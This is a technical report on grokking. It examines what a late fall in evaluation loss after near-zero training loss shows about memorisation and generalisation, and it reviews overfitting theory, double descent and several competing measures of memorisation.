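# What a late fall in evaluation loss after near-zero training loss says about memorisation and generalisation

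## Training loss, evaluation loss and the gap between them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers hold back other examples and test the network on them to see whether it works beyond those it was trained on. The scores on the two sets usually improve together, at least for a while. In some runs, however, the network fits its training examples almost perfectly, does badly on the withheld ones for a long time, and then gets much better at them, although nobody has added data or changed the procedure. Most accounts describe this as memorisation followed by generalisation, meaning that the network first stored the answers and later found the rule behind them. Whether the scores support this interpretation depends on what they measure.

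### Two sets of examples

Addition modulo 97 is a standard task in these experiments. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and sums wrap round at 97, as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such equations. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on a random half of them. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights using this half, called the training set. The other half, the evaluation set, is used only for measurement.

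Papers also call the withheld examples a validation set or a test set, though strictly the two differ. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reserves "test set" for data that nobody uses to choose the network's settings, but says that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies. "Evaluation" covers both here.

Researchers want to know the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. For photographs or text, the supply of possible examples is endless, so nobody can compute this loss exactly, and researchers estimate it from the evaluation set. An estimate from the training set would be biased, because training adjusts the weights to do well on those examples. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, the training and evaluation halves together contain every possible equation, so the average loss over the evaluation half is the exact expected loss on an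 equation the network has not seen.

At each training step, the procedure takes a batch of training examples, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. With about 4,700 training equations and batches of 512, an epoch takes ten steps, the last on a smaller batch. Tian and colleagues put the whole training set into every batch, so for them an epoch is one step. A delay of 10,000 epochs in one paper can therefore last ten times as many steps as a delay of 10,000 steps in another.

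### From logits to loss

For each input the network produces one raw score per candidate answer. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where zₖ is the logit of candidate k and n is the number of candidates. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for this kind of task, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If the first of those three candidates is right, the loss on the example is 0.41; if the third is right, it is 2.41. Training loss and evaluation loss are the averages of this number over the training and evaluation sets. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 candidates has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57. The loss can be higher if the network assigns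 the right answer less probability than an even spread would. At a probability of one in a million, for example, it is 13.8. An evaluation loss well above 4.57 is therefore a sign of confident errors.

Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss because it counts the share of examples on which the right answer has the highest logit, regardless of the margin.

Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, regardless of the data. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then applies the gradient update. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the first report of the late improvement, used η = 0.001 and λ = 1 in most of its experiments. With these values, decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that received no gradient updates would halve in about 700 steps.

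### Near zero is not zero

The network that Tian and colleagues trained got every training equation right from around epoch 1,000, when its training loss was about 0.002. Since the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability on the right answer, this corresponds to a p of exp(−0.002), or 0.998. The loss looks like zero on a plot with a linear vertical axis, but the gradient has not vanished. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the probability the network assigns minus the target probability (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). At a loss of 0.002, the gradient therefore still produces an upward push of 0.002 on the right logit and a downward push of the same total size on its rivals.

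| Loss on an example | Probability on the right answer | Push on the right logit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.57 (even spread over 97 answers) | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 0.00003 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

When the loss is small, the size of its gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is almost equal to the loss. This gradient shrinks as the fit improves but never reaches zero, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when a logit is infinite.

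Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers, which have a single layer of weights. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, adding any positive multiple of those weights to the current ones lowers the loss on every example. The gradient is therefore never zero at any finite weights. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the size of the weights grows as the logarithm of t.

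The proof extends to deep networks only in restricted cases. However, a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, behaved much as the theorem would suggest. Its training loss fell from 0.002 at epoch 400 to 0.0001 at epoch 2,000 and 0.00003 at epoch 4,000. Its weights were still growing at the end, long after it had begun to classify every training image correctly.

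In the modular-addition run, the network also kept learning after its training accuracy was perfect. Tian and colleagues, who used no weight decay, report that training loss had fallen from about 0.002 to about 0.0002 by the time evaluation accuracy approached 0.99.

That tenfold drop could come from larger logits alone, though. If the 96 wrong answers have equal logits, the right answer's logit must exceed theirs by about 10.8 for a loss of 0.002 and by about 13.1 for a loss of 0.0002. Multiplying every logit by 1.21 would produce that increase without changing any answer. A training loss that keeps falling therefore proves that the weights are still changing, but not that the network is learning anything new.

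A low average loss can also hide a wrong answer. A loss of 0.002 over 4,700 equations adds up to 9.4, and one equation with a probability of 0.00008 on its right answer would account for all of that if the rest were perfect. Low average loss usually comes with perfect accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, so a careful paper reports both.

A network's internal features can keep changing after it fits the training set perfectly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) examined 21 combinations of image dataset and network in the terminal phase, its name for the part of training after training error first reaches zero. During this phase, the networks' last-layer responses to images of the same class moved closer to a common average. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, evaluation accuracy rose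 in 18 of the 21 cases and fell in the other three, by at most 2.7 percentage points. The median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 points. Training past a perfect fit is therefore ordinary practice and usually improves accuracy slightly, so the main things to explain about the late improvement are its size and its delay.

### The gap

The generalisation gap is evaluation loss minus training loss. Some papers compute it from accuracies instead, as training accuracy minus evaluation accuracy.

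The gap can be small even when a model has learned nothing. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, which does about equally badly on both sets. On the 97-way task, both losses might start near 4.57, leaving a gap near zero. The gap becomes informative once training loss is low, but by then it nearly equals the evaluation loss. With a training loss of 0.002, the two differ by 0.002. A paper that reports both a closing gap and a falling evaluation loss at that stage has therefore given only one piece of evidence.

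The term "generalisation error" has two meanings. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, defines the gap as above and adds that people sometimes call it the generalisation error. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the term for the expected loss on new data, without subtracting the training loss. The untrained network's generalisation error is roughly zero under the first definition and roughly 4.57 under the second.

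### The curve at issue

Training loss drops early and stays close to zero. Evaluation loss may dip at first, but then it stays high or climbs, often well above the loss from uniform guessing, while training loss keeps shrinking. Much later, evaluation loss falls, in the clearest cases nearly to the training loss. In Power and colleagues' well-known run on division modulo 97, evaluation loss climbed from about step 100 to about step 100,000.

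The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, which stretches out the early part of training. Steps 1,000 to 100,000 take up the same width as steps 10 to 1,000, even though they make up 99% of the first 100,000 steps.

Here, "late fall" means a drop in evaluation loss that begins well after training loss is near zero. The better-known term, grokking, refers to a rise in evaluation accuracy from a low level long after training accuracy is near perfect. Definitions differ on how long the delay must be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, requires only that near-perfect evaluation accuracy come much later than near-perfect training accuracy. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts the epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% evaluation accuracy, and treats any positive number as a delay. Tian and colleagues require both accuracies to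 end at 95% or more, and evaluation accuracy to be below 50% when training accuracy first reaches 95%. A run in which evaluation accuracy trails by a few epochs would count as delayed in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* but would not meet Tian and colleagues' criteria.

A further difficulty is that *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* defines its measure as the delay "between memorising the training data and generalising", and counts reaching 99% on the training set as memorising. This labels the network as having memorised the data before anyone has looked inside it.

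### The usual inference, in four steps

Spelled out, the step from the curve to "it memorised, then it generalised" is really four steps:

1. Near-zero training loss together with high evaluation loss shows that the network has memorised its training examples.
2. The later fall in evaluation loss shows that the network now predicts unseen data better.
3. Better prediction of unseen data shows that the network has learned the rule that generates the answers.
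4. The rule has replaced what the network had memorised.

Few papers argue for all four, and many treat the whole sequence as something anyone can see in the plot. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) opens with a model that "first perfectly memorises its training data". *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, describes a model's good training accuracy and poor results on new data as "showing that it is memorizing the training examples".

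Checking whether a network has memorised its training set requires a definition of memorisation. As a working definition, a network has memorised an example if it gets the example right only because that example was in the training set. Average training and evaluation losses do not establish this for any particular example. There is also some evidence that the gap can close late without any memorisation. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces a late closing in a linear network that lacks the capacity to store its training sample, on a task with random noise. This case differs from the one in this report because the training error levels off at the noise in the task and never comes near zero. It is still evidence against treating every late closing of the gap as the end of a memorising phase.

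A fall in evaluation loss means better prediction only if the model did not see the evaluation examples in training. Even then, prediction is better only as the loss measures it, and the model may not give more correct answers.

Partial regularities also help a network predict unseen data, so a late fall in evaluation loss does not by itself show that the network has learned the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* goes further and says that the network at last "discovers a rule that generalizes". Under a random split of the addition table into halves, about half of the withheld equations have their mirror image in the training set. A network that had memorised its half and learned only that a + b equals b + a would therefore get about half of the evaluation set right without being able to add. Tian and colleagues forced every mirror pair into the same half and kept the network, the training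 settings and the size of the training set the same. In ten runs with different splits, evaluation accuracy stayed low and evaluation loss did not fall. They conclude that a late improvement is better read as a warning that the training data are thin for the size of the network than as a sign of hidden ability. Their result shows how much the late fall can depend on which examples the researchers happen to withhold. It does not show that a network which reaches 99% accuracy has learned only that a + b equals b + a, because that alone could not produce such high accuracy.

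The last step, replacement, goes furthest beyond what the loss curves show. *ILDR* describes the network's internal representations as reorganising and settling into a more compact form, which suggests that a new solution replaces the old one. The losses don't show whether this happens. A network that applies a rule, one that looks up the answer and one that can do both will all output 3 for 90 + 10 modulo 97, and their training loss on that equation can be the same.

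## Why near-zero training loss is taken for overfitting, and when it is not

Statisticians have long treated a perfect fit to the training data as a bad sign. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The warning depends on the assumptions that data contain noise, that a model that fits all the data also fits the noise, and that fitting the noise harms prediction.

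### The classical argument

Noise here means random error in the labels, such as a photograph of a dog labelled as a cat or a faulty thermometer reading. Suppose each observed value is y = f(x) + e, where f is the true relationship and e is a random error with variance σ². Even predicting with f itself gives an expected squared error of σ² on new observations. No predictor can do better on average, so σ² is the noise floor.

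On the training set, f would also have a loss of about σ². A model with a training loss well below that has matched some of the random errors, and a model with zero training loss has matched them all.

The usual reason for thinking that this harms prediction is the bias-variance decomposition. Imagine training the same kind of model on many training sets from the same source, and let f̂(x) be its prediction for an input x. Averaged over those training sets, the expected squared error on a new observation is

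[f(x) − average of f̂(x)]² + variance of f̂(x) + σ²

The squared bias is large when the model is too rigid to follow the true function f. The variance is large when the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set. Random errors differ between training sets, so a model that matches every error in one set will tend to make different predictions when trained on another. More flexibility lowers the bias and raises the variance, so evaluation loss should follow a U-shaped curve as models grow.

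In statistical learning theory, the capacity of a class of models is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small relative to the number of examples, the theory guarantees that training error is probably close to the error on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a high-capacity model lacks this guarantee but may still predict well.

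### Early stopping

Networks tend to fit the broad pattern in the data before they fit individual errors, so limiting the number of training steps has much the same effect as limiting the network's flexibility. In early stopping, researchers track evaluation loss during training and keep the weights from the step where it was lowest.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, tested the idea on a task with a known noise floor. Every target was 1 plus a random error of variance 1, so the best predictor outputs 1 everywhere, with an expected loss of 1. Training and evaluation loss first fell together, and the network came close to the best predictor. Once training loss dropped below 1, evaluation loss rose for the rest of the run.

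The damage can be worse for classifiers that output probabilities. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers with more weights than examples and partly random labels. If training never stops, the weights grow without limit, as Soudry and colleagues had shown, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Some new labels will contradict these near-certain predictions, so the expected loss goes to infinity. With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. But the paper's stopping time depends on the true weights, so in practice one has to estimate it from withheld data.

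Early stopping also pays in larger systems, mostly when data are scarce:

- **Image classification.** An unregularised network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, ended at 59.80% evaluation accuracy after peaking at 63.16%, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, report. They saw no such benefit on CIFAR-10.
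- **Adversarial training.** Here the training images include small changes designed to fool the network. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), early stopping cut the error on such images from 31.1% to 28.4%. With 20 million extra generated images, the best network in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) came at the end of training, so stopping early gained almost nothing.
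- **Language models.** A model in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) read the same limited text 100 times. Its evaluation loss was lowest at epoch 16, at 4.015, and rose from then on. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports 24,000 runs of a different type of language model, in which evaluation loss eventually rose at every model size and every amount of data.

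Stronger regularisation (any measure that discourages complicated solutions, such as weight decay) can sometimes prevent overfitting. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), ordinary language models still overfitted with a weight decay of 0.1, a common default. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a diffusion language model with 664 million weights had a higher evaluation loss than one with 257 million at the default weight decay (3.68 against 3.60), but a lower loss when the weight decay was raised for both (3.39 against 3.48).

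Early stopping assumes that once evaluation loss has started to rise, it won't later fall below its earlier minimum. Anyone who had stopped Power and colleagues' division run while evaluation loss was rising would have kept a network that got most unseen division problems wrong.

### Perfect fit without noise

In modular arithmetic every label is correct, so a network that fits the training equations exactly has fitted no noise, and its high evaluation loss must have another cause. Training on half of the addition table modulo 97 leaves about 4,705 entries unspecified, and each could be any of 97 numbers. About 97 to the power of 4,705 complete tables therefore fit the training half perfectly, and only one of them is addition.

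This can still count as overfitting, if the term means fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions worse than they could be. But the classical argument gives no reason to expect more training to make them worse still, because there are no random errors left to fit.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary image networks can fit pure noise. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one of the ten classes chosen at random, and kept these labels fixed throughout training. They then trained standard networks on the relabelled and original data with the same settings. The runs described below used neither weight decay nor random cropping.

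| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Evaluation accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Evaluation accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

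The training results are almost identical, while evaluation accuracy ranges from chance (10%) to nearly 86%. We therefore can't tell from training loss alone whether a network has learned something general about photographs or only stored a list of arbitrary labels.

Random labels took longer to fit by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network fit 95.20% of the random labels without changes to its settings. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered this only to 91.18%. But the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

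The flexibility at issue in the classical argument is therefore real. If training reached only simple functions, even when the network could represent more complex ones, random labels should have produced a high training error, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. They did not.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the networks do with true labels, because a network that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels may not store the correct ones in the same way.

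Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but their evaluation error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. Fitting noise harmed prediction in these runs, but networks that fitted a moderate amount of it still did better than guessing.

### How fitted noise can be harmless

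In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved that a model can fit noise exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. They studied linear models with more weights than training examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and they analysed the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Gradient descent reaches this solution when the weights start at zero.

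The mechanism is visible in a simplified case where each example has a few strong features that determine the answer and p weak, irrelevant ones, each with a small variance v.

1. The weak features of one training example form a vector of squared length about pv. If the label contains an error e, adding e/(pv) times this vector to the weights changes the output on that example by e. The model now fits the error.
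2. The weak features of a new example point in an almost unrelated direction. Their dot product with the training example's vector is typically about v√p in size, so the output on the new example changes by only about e/√p.
3. With n training examples, whose errors have variance σ², the changes partly cancel and add up to a variance of about nσ²/p.

With 100 examples and 10,000 weak features, the fitted errors add about 1% of σ² to the expected loss on new data, although the training loss is exactly zero.

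In the general theorem, the error due to noise is σ²(k/n + n/R), up to constant factors. Here k is the number of strong directions in the data, and the k/n term is the usual error from estimating k weights from n noisy examples. R is an effective number of weak directions, defined as the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of their squared variances. Overfitting is benign only if k is much smaller than n and R is much larger than n.

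These conditions are demanding. If the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, the variances must shrink only just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Many more patterns of variance qualify when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The result may not hold for other data or other ways of choosing among perfect fits. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the result can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, and *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) describes the precise behaviour under general norms as an open question.

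### Tempered overfitting

Many real networks seem to lie between harmless and ruinous overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by what happens to the expected error as the training set grows without limit. A method is benign if its error approaches the best possible error, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing (or infinity, for squared error), and tempered if it settles in between.

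The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, is a simple tempered method. It fits every training example by construction. If 10% of the training labels in a two-class task are wrong, about 10% of its answers on clean new examples will be wrong, however many training examples it has. Each wrong label causes errors only on new examples that are closest to the mislabelled one.

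Mallinar and colleagues found similar behaviour in deep networks. They flipped a share of the labels in two-class image tasks and trained the networks to a perfect fit. Evaluation error rose roughly in line with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not eliminate the error. When they stopped training early, the error approached zero as the training set grew, even with many wrong labels.

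This is consistent with the results of Bartlett and colleagues, because their favourable cases have more dimensions than examples, while Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed and let the number of examples grow. For kernel regression with a Laplace kernel, Mallinar and colleagues' formula gives an extra squared error of about σ²/d, where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the dimension of the data. The extra error is therefore about as large as the noise variance in one dimension and about 1% of it in 100 dimensions.

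### Double descent in model size

Bigger models often predict better, even though they should have more room to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model computed N random features of the image and learned one weight per feature for each digit class. As N grew, evaluation loss first fell and then rose, following the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every training example and was useless as a classifier. With still more features, the loss fell again, to below its first minimum. Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent.

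At the peak there are as many features as examples, so essentially only one setting of the weights fits the data exactly, and those weights are very large. With more features, many settings fit exactly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm. This norm and the evaluation loss both fell as the number of features increased. A network with one trained hidden layer followed a similar curve, peaking at around 40,000 weights for 4,000 images in ten classes.

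Every model beyond the peak had zero training loss, but they ranged from useless to the best in the experiment. These were separate models of different sizes, so the second descent is not a fall late in training. However, evaluation error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

Some statisticians dispute how new the curve is. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that for several methods Belkin and colleagues tested, the U-shaped curve returns if one counts the effective number of parameters instead of the raw number. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this criticism does not cover deep networks.

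### A larger gap can go with better predictions

Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, in the training and evaluation sets alike. A rigid model might get 20% wrong on both sets, so the gap between its training and evaluation error is zero. A flexible model might get 0% wrong in training and 12% in evaluation. Its gap is 12 percentage points, but it is the better predictor. Sterkenburg and colleagues derive the general rule that a model that fits noisy training data perfectly must have a gap at least as large as the noise rate, however good it is.

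The same was true of the random-feature models. The smallest had similar training and evaluation losses because they fitted neither set well. The largest had a wider gap between the two losses but a lower evaluation loss.

The gap is more informative about confidence. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), an image network's probabilities were accurate early in training, when the gap was small. As the gap widened, the network became overconfident on new images. Overconfidence can raise evaluation loss even if the share of correct answers does not fall.

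### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory. A 150th-order polynomial can fit pure noise and still recover a simple curve from clean data if higher-order terms are penalised more heavily. With such a preference, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, a model can represent almost anything but settles on a simple solution if one fits. Gaussian processes, a much older method, reproduce the results that Zhang and colleagues obtained with partly random labels.

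Wilson also points to a bound that has existed for decades. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the model's answers. Take 50,000 training examples, zero training error and δ = 0.05. If the model compresses to 1,000 bits, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 8%. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and for a model that has stored it the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound can therefore separate two networks with the same training error. For real networks it is looser but not empty: Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

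Sterkenburg and colleagues think that this leaves the main question open. Classical theory connects the simplicity of a class of models with a small generalisation gap, whatever the data are like. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds. The compression bound is tight only if compressible models fit the data, which is an assumption about the world or about how people collect data. Wilson would reply that real data do have this kind of structure, and that networks favour it. That seems plausible for photographs and text, but it is an empirical claim that the bound does not prove.

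Both sides accept that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well. Their dispute is mainly about finished models, and Wilson explicitly excludes grokking. A preference for simple solutions doesn't by itself explain why a network would reach one only after a hundred thousand steps.

The classical warning still holds for some systems, including diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from corrupted ones. In *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove that in most practical settings such a model cannot have a very low loss on both the training data and new data, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. They also trained networks of increasing size to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. The smallest produced poor images, medium-sized ones produced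 good new images, and the largest reproduced their training images. Evaluation loss followed the classical U-shaped curve, with no second descent. They identify early stopping as one of the protections against this in practice.

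## What counts as memorisation

Whether a network that fits its training data perfectly has memorised it depends partly on the definition. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes memorisation as the rote storage of specific training data and contrasts it with generalisation, but adds that working definitions vary a good deal. Researchers may say a network has memorised when it fits labels no rule could predict, gets an example right only if it has seen it, reproduces text word for word, stores a certain number of bits about its data, or contains something like a lookup table.

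### Three learners

Addition modulo 5 has 25 equations. Suppose that 15 of them form the training set and that one of these has a wrong label, say 2 + 4 = 3 instead of 1. The other ten, all correct, form the evaluation set. Consider three imaginary learners:

- **Learner A** stores the 15 training equations in a table and guesses evenly among the five answers on anything else.
- **Learner B** applies the rule of addition everywhere, and so misses the wrong label.
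- **Learner C** applies the rule everywhere except on 2 + 4, for which it has stored the answer 3.

Whenever a learner has an answer, let it assign that answer a probability of 0.99 and split the rest evenly among the other four.

| Learner | Training accuracy | Training loss | Evaluation accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (table) | 15 of 15 | 0.01 | 20%, by luck | 1.61 |
| B (rule) | 14 of 15 | 0.41 | 100% | 0.01 |
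| C (rule and exception) | 15 of 15 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 |

A and C have the same training loss, and B and C have the same evaluation loss, so we need both losses to tell all three learners apart. This works only because one of the 15 labels is wrong. If all the labels were correct, B and C would behave identically.

### Labels that no rule predicts

The clearest case of memorisation is a network that reproduces a training label that could not be predicted from the rest of the data. A and C both answer 3 to 2 + 4, so each must have stored something about that equation. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels memorised in the same sense. This criterion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't apply to the 14 correct equations.

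In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) measured memorisation alongside a learnable task. They trained small transformers to produce the score matrix for aligning two five-letter strings, where a fixed rule determines the matrix. They also attached four random bits to each matrix, drawn once per example and then kept fixed. Accuracy on these bits measures how well the network has memorised individual examples, and accuracy on withheld matrices measures how well it has learned the rule.

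With larger training sets, the networks fitted the matrices before they fitted the much shorter strings of random bits. Accuracy on withheld matrices started to rise while the networks were still memorising the bits, so generalisation can begin before memorisation finishes. But the bits are a separate target, so they are only a rough guide to how much of the matrices the networks memorised.

### The leave-one-out score

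The working definition of memorisation used so far is getting an example right only because it was in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a number:

score = P(right on the example, if trained with it) − P(right on the example, if trained without it)

A prediction is "right" if it matches the label in the training set, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. Feldman counts a label as memorised if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

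Learner A always gets a stored equation right and would guess it correctly one time in five without having seen it, so it scores 0.8 on all 15 equations. Learner B scores 0 on every equation, assuming it can learn the rule from the other 14. Learner C scores 0 on the correct equations and 1 on the wrong one, because it would answer 1 instead of 3 if it hadn't seen the wrong one.

As Feldman points out, the expected average score equals the expected generalisation gap in accuracy. Averaged over random choices of training set, the first probability is the training accuracy, and the second is the accuracy on unseen examples, which is the evaluation accuracy. The equality requires evaluation labels from the same source as the training labels, errors included. If one evaluation label in 15 were wrong too, C's evaluation accuracy would be 14/15, and its gap would match its average score of 1/15.

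Feldman's definition makes part of the usual account of a late fall true automatically. Suppose training accuracy stays at 100% while evaluation accuracy rises from 5% to 99%. The average memorisation score then falls from 0.95 to 0.01. By this definition the network did memorise first and generalise later, but that only restates the two accuracies and doesn't show what the network stores. A network that learned the rule and kept its whole table of training examples would also score zero on every correct equation, because it would get each one right even if it had been left out of training.

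Similar examples can also hide the fact that a learner is storing answers. Suppose a learner stores answers in a table but treats a + b and b + a as the same question. If both are in the training set, both have a memorisation score of zero, because the learner can answer either one from the other.

### Word-for-word reproduction

Researchers often ask whether a language model will reproduce passages from its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2019 definition from Carlini and colleagues, under which a model has memorised a passage if it produces the second half when given the first. A later definition accepts any prompt that makes the model produce the passage.

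Morris and colleagues object that a model can produce text it has not stored. A model asked to repeat "cat" a thousand times need not have memorised the resulting string, and a model that can add will complete sums it has never seen. Of the three learners, B completes all 14 correct training equations without having stored any of them.

Comparing a model's success on training text and unseen text helps distinguish memorisation from generalisation. Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated web passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), then gave them the first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage. Models trained on large sets completed only a small share, almost the same as for passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues attribute these remaining successes to generalisation.

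Testing for word-for-word reproduction can also miss information that a model holds. In some cases, Morris and colleagues could tell from the loss alone which passages had been in the training set, scoring 0.97 where guessing would score 0.5, even though the model completed none of them.

### Information in bits

Morris and colleagues instead measure how much a trained model shortens the description of an example. An outcome with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so a better prediction means a shorter code. To separate memorisation from general knowledge, they subtract the savings that a reference model would provide. Their estimate amounts to

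unintended memorisation = log₂ p(trained model) − log₂ p(reference model)

or zero if the reference model assigns the example a higher probability.

The first experiments used sequences of random tokens, which contain nothing general to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the training set grew, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

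The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applies the same idea to random labels and finds only 0.785 bits per weight in its small transformers. Some of those networks had ample capacity to memorise their modular-division training set but generalised without delay, so a network that can memorise a dataset will not necessarily do so before generalising.

Morris and colleagues found that, on real text, evaluation loss started to fall once the training set held more information than the model could store. They call this "grokking", but they were comparing models trained on different amounts of data, not observing a late change within one run.

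For the three learners, the result depends on the reference model. With uniform guessing as the reference, A and C each hold 34.6 bits about the training labels, and B holds 32.3, although it has stored no equation. If the reference is learner B, which applies the addition rule, A and C each hold 8.6 bits of unintended memorisation, all from the wrong label. A's 14 correct entries add nothing, because the rule predicts them equally well. The method then counts A's remaining 26 bits as generalisation, although A can't generalise.

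### A lookup table inside the network

The last sense concerns how a network computes its answers. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. A lookup-like circuit recognises particular inputs and returns the answers stored for them. Researchers can tell that a network has a lookup-like circuit only by examining or altering its internal workings.

A model made of lookup tables can still generalise. *Learning and Memorization* reports that a single table fails on new inputs, but that a deep network of many small tables does much better than chance on new images. Each small table receives only part of the information, so a new image can match entries filled in during training in many of them.

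| Measure | A (table) | B (rule) | C (rule and exception) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the wrong label | yes | no | yes |
| Average leave-one-out score | 0.80 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Training equations completed | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Bits beyond uniform guessing | 34.6 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| Bits beyond the rule | 8.6 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Lookup entries | 15 | 0 | 1 |

C is much closer to B than to A in average score and number of lookup entries, but is identical to A on every other measure. A paper that reports memorisation therefore needs to state which measure it used.

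### Why storing rare examples can help

Feldman argues that predicting well on new data can require memorisation. Photographs of birds, for instance, fall into many groups by species, pose and background. A few groups are common, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the photographs, a pattern called a long tail. Many rare groups will appear exactly once in a training set.

1. If the other photographs don't reveal the label of such a singleton, a learner can get it right reliably only by memorising it.
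2. If the group makes up about 1/n of all photographs, storing the label helps with later members of the group and can reduce the overall error by about 1/n. If the group is far rarer than that, storing the label has almost no benefit.
3. A single example does not reveal which of these cases applies, so a learner that wants the benefit has to store both kinds.

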